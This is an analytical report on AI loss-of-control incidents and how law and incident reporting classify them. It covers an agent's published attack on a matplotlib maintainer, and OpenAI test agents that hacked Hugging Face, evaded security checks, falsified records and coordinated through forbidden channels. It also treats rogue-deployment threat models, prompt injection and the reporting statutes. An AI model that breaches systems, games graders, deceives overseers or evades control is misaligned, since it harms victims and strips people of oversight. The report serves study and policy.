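Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%. Its code proposal, its attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the attack was long, full of invented details and published too quickly for a person to have researched it by hand. He sees a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack. The operator is anonymous, could have made up his statement and the file, and was able to send the agent messages throughout. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that there was no independent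 agent and a human wrote the post or prompted it by hand in a chat.

By Carlsmith's definition, the agent could have gone rogue only in the first case, and only if trying to shame a maintainer into accepting code counts as problematic power-seeking. It was at least an attempt to gain influence over someone who had rejected the code. The operator might still have been reckless or negligent. Shambaugh distinguishes a version in which the operator wrote a combative file that made an attack predictable from one in which the agent gradually rewrote the file itself. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to do this, and this agent's file ended with "This file is yours to evolve." The operator says he doesn't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech appeared or changed.

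This makes the file's wording weaker evidence of intent. A specification shows what people intended only if people wrote it, and outsiders can't tell which lines the operator wrote and which the agent wrote. The designer's intentions are no easier to establish, because the operator used models from several companies and hasn't said which one wrote the attack. He switched between them so that no one company could see everything the agent did. The AI Incident Database lists both the language model and the person who deployed the agent as unknown.

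Shambaugh thinks it makes little practical difference which version is true. In each, he argues, personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace, and if an agent can write one without anyone intending it, somebody else can easily get an agent to write one on purpose.

A page on the agent's website, *About MJ Rathbun*, describes an interest in earning cryptocurrency to pay for more access to AI models. Neither the task the operator quotes nor the published file mentions this. If the operator asked for it, the agent was seeking money because he wanted it to. If the agent added it unprompted, this would be clearer evidence of unintended power-seeking than the attack, although there is no sign that the agent ever earned anything. A complete log of the agent's activity might show who wrote what, but outsiders have only the record of its actions on GitHub.

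## Are contained incidents early forms of a larger loss?

The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer left few records. Later in 2026, agents caused more serious incidents during AI companies' own tests. For the largest of these, the company had detailed logs, including the reasoning the agents wrote before they acted. People eventually contained the agents. People disagree strongly about whether we can learn anything from such incidents about a loss of control that nobody could contain.

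### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives another, based on six days at OpenAI's offices and the records of about 1,300 agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

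OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI gave the agents no internet access and meant them to work separately. It also left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, to find out what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

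ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the program can't be exploited with the specified flaw, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in an internal service they all used, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another there. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

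The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would look through their records and fail them for cheating, so they began several large projects to deceive the grader or find out how it worked. Some thought Hugging Face might hold clues. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and early the next morning agents began extracting files from the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. The daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline add up to 17,613 actions, according to the blogger Dubach.

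The agents were afraid of a grader that did not exist. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated days earlier.

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, a week before OpenAI noticed what they had been doing. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents then gained full administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests, and the next day OpenAI connected the tests with the break-in. By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly without knowing who was behind it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face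 systems, companies say*).

The companies could change passwords and rebuild servers, but they could not make the exposed data private again. Agents had shared some private Hugging Face records on their message board and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

The behaviour had started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By the end of the month, agents had reached the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI had seen both the internet access and the messages. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the service they were using as a message board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the messages, and restarted its tests. The people in charge did not yet understand what the messages were for, and within days new agents had created another board.

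### Real targets by mistake

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, notes that Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to organisations' live systems. The models had been assigned to attack targets in tests, and those targets were real by mistake.

How much the Anthropic breaches reveal about the models depends on whether the models had evidence that the targets were real, and what they did with it. If they believed the wrong information they were given, they made a factual mistake, and whoever supplied the information is mostly to blame. If they recognized that the targets were real and continued anyway, we learn something about the models themselves.

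OpenAI's agents did have such evidence. One wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. The agents fairly clearly went rogue by Carlsmith's definition, since they were acquiring access that neither the testers nor the designers wanted them to have.

### Two collections of smaller incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory collects incidents from ordinary use of AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, mostly from software developers who posted on the social network X about AI systems they were using at work. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), more than 300 of them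 came from July, almost twice as many as in June. The incidents include AI systems lying, ignoring instructions and escaping their users' control.

According to Bollinger and colleagues, the Observatory searches publicly shared conversation logs for signs of scheming, deception and similar behaviour. To decide whether an act was unintended, it has to rely largely on the log and on what the user says he wanted. This works well when the log contains a clear instruction that the AI disobeyed, but less well when the instruction was vague. For example, a developer who types "clean up this folder", loses a file he needed and posts angrily about it may sincerely remember giving a clearer instruction than he did.

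METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller and stricter collection. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, it listed 44 cases in which agents deliberately took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for deception and for "overreach", meaning how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond the limits its user had set (METR, 2026). An agent that deletes the wrong file because it misread the name would not count. METR also leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

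Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests, where METR was the user and knew what it wanted. Two come anonymously from companies. The other 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports about its models. For these, METR mostly has to trust the company's description, which is sometimes very short.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all of them. In July, OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of agents' reasoning to the tests in question.

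### Why the counts are not failure rates

Neither collection tells us how often AI systems act against their users' wishes, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. The number of incidents in the Observatory's records depends on four things, roughly as follows:

reports = tasks × rate of misbehaviour × share noticed × share posted

Suppose that from one month to the next, people give agents 20% more tasks, notice 25% more of the misbehaviour, and publicly report 30% more of what they notice. The number of reports nearly doubles (1.2 × 1.25 × 1.3 = 1.95), even though the agents behave as they did before. Something like this may have happened in July, when the news about Hugging Face gave developers a reason to look harder at their own agents and share what they found.

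June is also a poor baseline. If the total of 1,600 runs to the end of July, then January to May averaged roughly 230 incidents a month, while June had just over 150. July's near-doubling would then be partly a rebound from an unusually low month.

The Observatory says its figures probably underestimate the true number. This seems right, since most people who notice an AI disobeying them don't post about it on X. But because we don't know the size of the undercount, we can't tell from these figures whether the problem is growing.

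METR's 44 cases are a selection too. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Almost half the collection comes from Anthropic's reports, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave.

We can estimate some proportions for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of them. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Either figure would be misleading as a general rate of misbehaviour, because what an agent did depended heavily on whether it had found the other agents.

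### The case for weak security

People who blame weak security can point to several lapses. The service that agents used as a message board was also connected to the internet. Someone had left the Hugging Face credentials in public view. The agents launched part of their attack from computers at Modal, a cloud company. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that a customer had published an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code there. Willison files the episode under "accidental cyberattacks". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

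OpenAI's own measurements support this reading. It calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It also built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it during ExploitGym tasks, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. On this evidence, the attack shows what happens when a company removes its safeguards and isn't watching, and we can infer little from it about the AI systems most people use.

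This is a good argument about the risk from a single agent, but it is weaker for large numbers of agents. Suppose an agent with an impossible task attacks outside systems in one run out of ten, and better safeguards reduce the rate to one in a thousand. If a company launches 20,000 such agents, about 20 will still attack outside systems. In July, one agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board.

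The agents also used several flaws that nobody had known about. A company can fix only the flaws it knows about, so any list of precautions will be incomplete against an agent that is good at finding new flaws.

### The case for shortcuts

Another reading is that the agents were only trying to finish their tasks. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI compares the attack to an old experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without the program seeking power.

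Bollinger and colleagues describe a typical incident. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine request to fix a bug. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. They say the agent was working as designed. It was not working against its operators, and it gained nothing from the outage.

Much in the July records supports this view. The agent that coordinated the largest projects had hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to its own test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although an AI that wanted power for its own sake would have had good reason to continue.

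In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task or unethical. They found none that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One agent justified carrying on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". These findings make it very hard to believe Fortune's earlier suggestion, made in July, that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating.

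Fortune also reported that the agents wanted answers to the test. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a primary cause, but Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted information about the grader. They had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results carefully. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records, and 66 as having a broader interest in gaining passwords or computers that the group could share.

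That last figure shows that an agent can seek power even when it is only completing a task. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, and they collected passwords and administrator access because these helped them get one. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The modest goal is still reassuring, because an agent that seeks power to pass a test has no further use for it once the test is over and will probably give it up.

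However, some agents did things that didn't help with their own tests. Progress on the group's projects often depended on an agent risking its own task in an experiment whose results only the others would see. When an agent had little time left, others pressured it to volunteer, and several agents ended their own runs this way. This behavior fits poorly with both the idea of an AI trying to preserve itself and the example of the boat, which only collected points for itself.

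### The case for a warning shot

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It says the attack is evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get round technical controls, work together through forbidden channels and do dangerous things that no human told them to do. It says the models' abilities could allow a real loss of control, but does not say that one has happened. Calling the attack a warning to the whole world also suits OpenAI, because it makes the attack sound less like one company's negligence.

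Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience make a similar claim about the Observatory's incidents. Common Dreams quotes them as seeing "precisely the precursor behaviors" that could develop into high-stakes scheming and a loss-of-control emergency as AI systems become more capable. They want governments to monitor these behaviours as they monitor disease outbreaks. The comparison is apt, but most infections don't lead to epidemics, and doctors know which ones to worry about only because they have seen epidemics before. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that they could not test their detection methods on real losses of control "because none have been confirmed". They knew about the Observatory's hundreds of incidents, but evidently did not consider them confirmed losses of control.

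The attack on Hugging Face gives better reasons for concern than the number of incidents does. The most worrying is that the agents' scruples did little to stop them. Some refused to take part, and one proposal to email a dataset's owner failed because another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating people to get access. But most agents that expressed doubts went on anyway. OpenAI describes one that wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real computers, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Thorstad's point about the bank was that an agent may care about things besides its goal and therefore not steal, but most of the agents that expressed doubts stole despite showing some sign of caring about other things.

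Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered telling a human what the others were doing, and that none tried. Some had no obvious way to do so, and some wrote that it was not their task. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that well-behaved AIs will help people catch misbehaving ones.

The agents also learned to falsify their own records. Among the agents whose records the investigators examined, at least 20% showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% succeeded in places, though only in small and rather obvious tests. They wanted to fool the automated grader and almost never wrote about fooling people, but human investigators later had to read the same altered records. If agents with the same abilities did want to mislead people, they would not need to learn much more.

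OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. The training rewarded some of this cheating, and OpenAI thinks that may have made the model more likely to try the same methods in July. So a company can produce these tendencies by accident while trying to make its models better at their work.

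The investigation behind much of this evidence has a serious weakness, because it relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they used that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search and summarise it. They say it made errors that they took some time to catch, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could have deliberately misled them without their noticing. They suspect that its summaries were, if anything, too charitable about deception, and that they may have overstated how well the agents coordinated.

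### What the experiments add

The experiments don't settle the matter either. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" after assessing studies they had found by August 2025. They published their review after the July attack, but it did not assess any of the 2026 incidents.

The attack on Hugging Face partly answers their main complaint, that most experiments are unlike real use. OpenAI had not designed the test to tempt the agents into misbehaving, and the servers the agents broke into belonged to a real company. Uuk and colleagues rated reward hacking weakly plausible based on two studies. In one, models progressed from simple cheating to tampering directly with their own reward, though Uuk and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed this under natural conditions. The agents' attempts to tamper with the grader look like a good example of reward hacking.

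The attack gives more mixed evidence of situational awareness, which is an AI's ability to know what it is and what situation it is in, and to act on this knowledge. Uuk and colleagues judged this ability "weakly implausible" in the systems they reviewed. The agents in July were aware enough to be dangerous. They knew that they were taking a test, found the paper that described it and worked out how to calculate the answers. But they misunderstood how OpenAI graded them. They did not know that they had already passed, and spent days on an elaborate crime that could not improve their scores.

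However, an incident is no substitute for an experiment. Nobody ran the same agents with tasks they could complete, or without a message board, to see which condition mattered most. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic study of the most dangerous properties, because it would give an AI a real chance to do the thing they fear. If they are right, accidents will remain the most realistic evidence available.

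### What growth would look like

A larger loss of control would probably differ from these incidents in kind as well as size. The agents would keep going after people tried to stop them, resist correction, and hold on to what they gained.

| Sign | What happened in July 2026 | What would show growth |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Notes and tools outlasted the agents that made them | Agents keep running after people try to end their runs |
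| Resistance to correction | Agents got round automated checks that blocked their next step | Agents disable monitoring, or hide from people who are looking for them |
| Lasting resources | Agents used stolen passwords and access until the companies shut them out | Agents keep money, computers or access that survive a thorough search |

The July evidence on persistence is mixed. As far as the investigators could tell, no agent continued after its run ended, but the group's work did. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that second agent went on to direct hundreds of others. When OpenAI deleted the earlier board, new agents that had never seen it built another. Deleting every message and stopping every agent therefore does not solve the problem if the next batch runs on the same model.

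A larger loss could begin inside an AI company if agents with access to its research computers kept a hidden group running, drew later models into it, and interfered with the systems meant to detect them, while the company gave its AIs more and more of its own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk of such "rogue deployments" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says that some of the 44 incidents it describes were close in severity to what agents would have to do to set up a minimal rogue deployment, but that making one able to withstand a determined effort to shut it down seemed well beyond what agents had shown they could do. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a research cluster, which is presumably part of what a rogue deployment would need. OpenAI stopped them within days of noticing.

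The July agents frequently evaded automated security checks, but mostly in a short-sighted way, when a check blocked their next step. When Hugging Face locked them out, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another told the board that its password no longer worked. They behaved more like users facing a technical fault than like rebels. But people ended these agents' runs and cancelled their passwords without first asking them to stop, so we don't know whether they would have obeyed. Finding out would be useful because an agent that ignores a plain order to stop, from someone it recognizes as being in charge, is much closer to the cases people fear than one that merely exceeds its instructions.

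A small incident could be better evidence that loss of control is growing than a large one. If an agent secretly paid for a rented server for a year and moved its files whenever someone looked for them, it might harm nobody. The incident would rank far below the attack on Hugging Face on the severity axis of *The Loss of Control Playbook*, but it would show persistence, resistance and lasting resources. If a coding agent deleted a database ten times as valuable as one lost in an earlier incident, then stopped when told, the greater damage would not mean that control had weakened.

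A rise in the Observatory's monthly count would not show growth in this sense either. It might raise the warning level of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, but a thousand agents that each tell one lie and then obey are no harder to stop than a hundred. We also should not infer much from the agents calling themselves a "swarm" and a "collective" or speaking of "permadeath", because they learned to write from human text, which includes many stories about swarms.

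A fall in recorded incidents would be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it requires monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If this works, the number of recorded incidents should fall, but it would also fall if agents became better at hiding them. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report, and Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe ones. Nearly all known incidents are contained, partly because an incident is much easier to contain once somebody has noticed it.

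## What the classification changes in law and incident reporting

After a company contains an incident, it has to decide whether to report it, and the victims have to decide whom to sue. Some reporting rules apply only if nobody told the AI to do what it did. Others apply regardless of intent, but usually only if the harm is great enough. Liability depends mostly on what the people responsible wanted and knew, and how careful they were.

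### The US agencies' definition

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. The practices centre on the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. SI stands for "super intelligence", but the agent needn't be superintelligent. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

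An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If a company tells an agent to test a copy of its payroll software, and the agent breaks into the real payroll system to look for examples, the break-in is a control incident. But if the agent broke in because a criminal had hidden an instruction in one of its files, the agencies treat the break-in as instructed, since an adversarial source directed it. They do the same if someone deliberately built a backdoor into the model and then used it.

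More precisely, they say that such actions are not the *primary cause* of a control incident, which allows for mixed cases. If the hidden text told the agent only to copy a password, and the agent also deleted the log of its actions, the deletion might itself be a control incident.

A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example might be an agent finding an open route to the internet and trying to use it just as its run ends.

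The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The July attack was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. A control incident can also occur without hacking, for example if an agent moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation. The distinction helps explain why planted instructions fall outside the definition of a control incident. The criminal is using the payroll agent as a tool, and security teams already have procedures for people who misuse other people's computers.

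The doomsday cult's AI also falls outside, as long as it does what the cult ordered. A model with a secret loyalty probably does too, because somebody put the loyalty there on purpose. The case of an ordinary user is less obvious. If a bank's customer innocently asks the bank's assistant for a bigger overdraft, and the assistant alters the bank's records to give her one, the action is uninstructed on a literal reading. Although she asked for the overdraft, she is neither the operator nor an adversary. That seems right, since the bank set the limits that the assistant broke.

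The agencies' recommendations are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend that a laboratory notify the people whose systems its agents compromised, meet its legal duties, and then share what it knows about the incident with NIST and the NSA. A voluntary report should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as describe which systems it got into.

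### Two objections

One objection is that investigators rarely know during an incident whether anyone instructed the agent. More than 400 people discussed such problems at a NIST workshop in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that ordinary security monitoring may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what happened, because an AI can act differently under similar conditions. Backdoors are even harder to investigate, as the auditors of the secretly loyal models found.

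When Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, it did not have OpenAI's logs, which contained the evidence that nobody had ordered the attack. The agencies recommend that companies keep tamper-proof logs, have humans verify the key facts, and use models from a different family to check them. These precautions are sensible, but they help only with a laboratory's own agents and mostly after an incident.

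The company that holds the logs may also prefer the finding that hidden text caused the break-in, because the company would then look like a victim of crime. Customers may stop trusting its agent if they learn that it acted uninstructed.

The other objection is that outside victims suffer the same harm either way. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga raises this objection in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by four AI companies between July and October 2026, of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or tests. He says about half the incidents reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so the NIST document was not written for them. He also complains that the definition leaves out prompt injection and backdoored models.

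Mitiga sells services for detecting and responding to attacks on cloud systems, and much of what he recommends, such as keeping cloud logs for longer and searching for access that an agent left behind, is the kind of work it does. His figures on delay are still good evidence for some of these recommendations. He says that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days. With logs kept that long, Australia would have had six days left to save its evidence, and the three companies would have lost theirs.

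He is less fair about the document's contents. The agencies do tell laboratories to notify victims, including those whose systems an agent only passed through, and to set up channels for outsiders to report problems. But the practices are voluntary, so victims can't insist on them.

People who run industrial machinery have had a similar argument. Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* criticises people in insurance and medical devices who assume that unintentional incidents are not cyber incidents. One counterexample it gives is a 2008 power cut in Florida, which began with an operator's unexplained actions and affected about three million people.

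### Why the cause still matters

The best reply to both objections is that different causes need different investigations. If hidden text made an agent break into the payroll system, the company should find the text, warn other possible recipients and look for its author. It might safely redeploy the same model that afternoon with a better filter. If the model has a backdoor, every copy is suspect, and investigators need to examine its training data and the people who had access to it. If nobody instructed the agent to break in, they need to find out what in its training or task led it to do so, and whether similar agents are doing the same. The agencies recommend pausing similar agents and, before restarting them, checking that the new controls would have caught the incident.

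NIST may build this distinction into its general guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, similarly classes unauthorised decisions as unintentional AI failures, and backdoors and poisoned data as intentional ones.

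The reply justifies sorting incidents by cause after an investigation, but not delaying warnings until then, because a warning is most useful at the start, when the cause is least certain. The near-miss category helps a little. A company that can't tell whether hidden text caused the break-in could at least report that its agent came close to a control incident, because obeying a stranger's text shows that an agent's limits are weak.

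The purpose of a report also matters. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should base the rules for reporting cyber incidents on public policy goals. A report meant to warn the next victim can be sent before the cause is known, but the cause is the most important information when the goal is to learn whether AIs are becoming harder to control. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an association of AI companies, separates formal reports to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. The agencies' practices mostly concern this exchange, while formal reporting duties come from legislation.

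### What the statutes cover

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents.

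1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such behaviour don't count.

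A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading "the control of its frontier developer or user".

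The statute does not define loss of control. Suppose an AI locks a hospital's staff out of a ventilator for ten minutes and a patient dies. This would count as loss of control under the EU's definition, because people lost the ability to direct or shut down the AI. It would not count under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because they regained control too easily. A developer and the state could each argue for the definition that suited them.

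Only the fourth kind of event can be reportable without harm. An AI that copied itself to a rented server and hid there for a year would not fall under the first kind, since nobody was hurt. Its developer would have to report it only if the AI had used deception and the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 with changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and New York's amended clause on deception closely follows California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The Act covers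 only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic institutions (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days. Accounts from the time of signing differ on when the 72 hours begin. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers must report whenever they reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, say the period starts when the developer determines that one has. The second reading could allow later reports, because a developer might reasonably believe an incident has occurred a month before determining that it has.

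Intention matters most in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It lists seven "loss-of-control scenarios", five of which compare what an AI does with what its designers or operators wanted: it behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, breaks their rules, changes its safety constraints without authorisation, goes beyond the scope they intended, or pursues goals they did not intend. In the other two, the AI subverts oversight or shutdown, or behaves so unpredictably that it harms humanity.

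Read literally, the list includes a calendar assistant that books a meeting on the wrong day. The bill also treats disagreement between the people responsible for an AI in the opposite way to Carlsmith, who doesn't count an AI as rogue if either its user or its designer intended what it did. Under the bill, it seems to be enough that the AI broke the rules of either its designer or its operator, so a model that copies itself at a user's request, against its designer's rules, would be in a loss-of-control scenario.

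The bill would require developers to submit their models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would fine them at least $1 million a day if they refused. Unlike the state laws, it would not require them to report incidents. The wide list would therefore mainly determine what the department tests for, and a wide list does less damage in testing than in incident reporting.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition does not depend on anyone's intent. The Code of Practice, which companies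 can sign to show that they comply, gives them two days to file a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five on a serious cybersecurity breach, ten on a death and fifteen on most other serious harm. The Code's examples of a serious cybersecurity breach include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out.

### A contained escape

Three cases show how these rules work. In the first, agents a company is testing break into another firm's servers. People stop them within days, and nobody is hurt. This is roughly what happened in July, and it fits the US agencies' definition well.

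Under SB 53, OpenAI's duty to report would depend on the clause about deception. Agents bypassed real security checks, though a lawyer might argue that those that falsified their records for a nonexistent grader subverted nothing. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deceit. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot for the world, so denying that it showed an increased risk would be awkward.

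The EU's rules look simpler because the Code mentions cyberattacks by name, but the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, which gives the company an argument for not reporting the incident. That argument is weaker because the other agents ran on a public model.

If we count from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its tests with the break-in, the Code's deadline would have been 25 July and California's would have been 4 August. If New York's law had been in force, its deadline could have been 23 July. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has filed in California, because reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymised annual summary.

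The state may still learn indirectly of an escape that doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must normally send Cal OES a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

### A deliberate release

In the second case, a man downloads a model, gives it tools and orders it to spread to strangers' computers and steal money. This is not a control incident under the US agencies' definition, because the operator directed it. It would probably become one if the model continued after he ordered it to stop. He is unlikely to report either the original attack or the model's failure to stop.

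SB 53 doesn't oblige him to, because he is not a frontier developer. The company that trained the model might be, but the model may be too small to count. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token, or piece of text, in the training data. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 6.5 × 10^24

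which is about a fifteenth of the threshold. A model of that size can run on one or two good processors, so it suits somebody who wants it to spread. It is also below 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The size of a training run is a reasonable guide to which laboratories are at the frontier, but a poor guide to which models a criminal could set loose.

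A company that trains a large enough model must report any critical safety incident involving the model that it learns of, even if someone outside the company caused it. This duty applies only if someone was hurt, the damage was enormous, or the model deceived the company itself.

A 2022 federal law will require many operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, whoever caused them, so it could cover some victims of an AI's break-ins. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) notes that the rule needed to implement the law was still under White House review on 11 November 2026. Until the rule takes effect, CISA only encourages most private organisations to report. If someone deliberately releases an AI that steals a few million dollars from ordinary businesses, that could therefore be a serious crime that no AI reporting law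 requires anyone to disclose.

### An act whose instruction nobody can establish

The third case is an agent that pays a manufacturer's suppliers. It sends $2 million to an unknown account, and its operator denies ordering the payment. That day the agent had read an email with hidden text telling it to pay a *different* account, so the text may have confused it or been unrelated to the payment.

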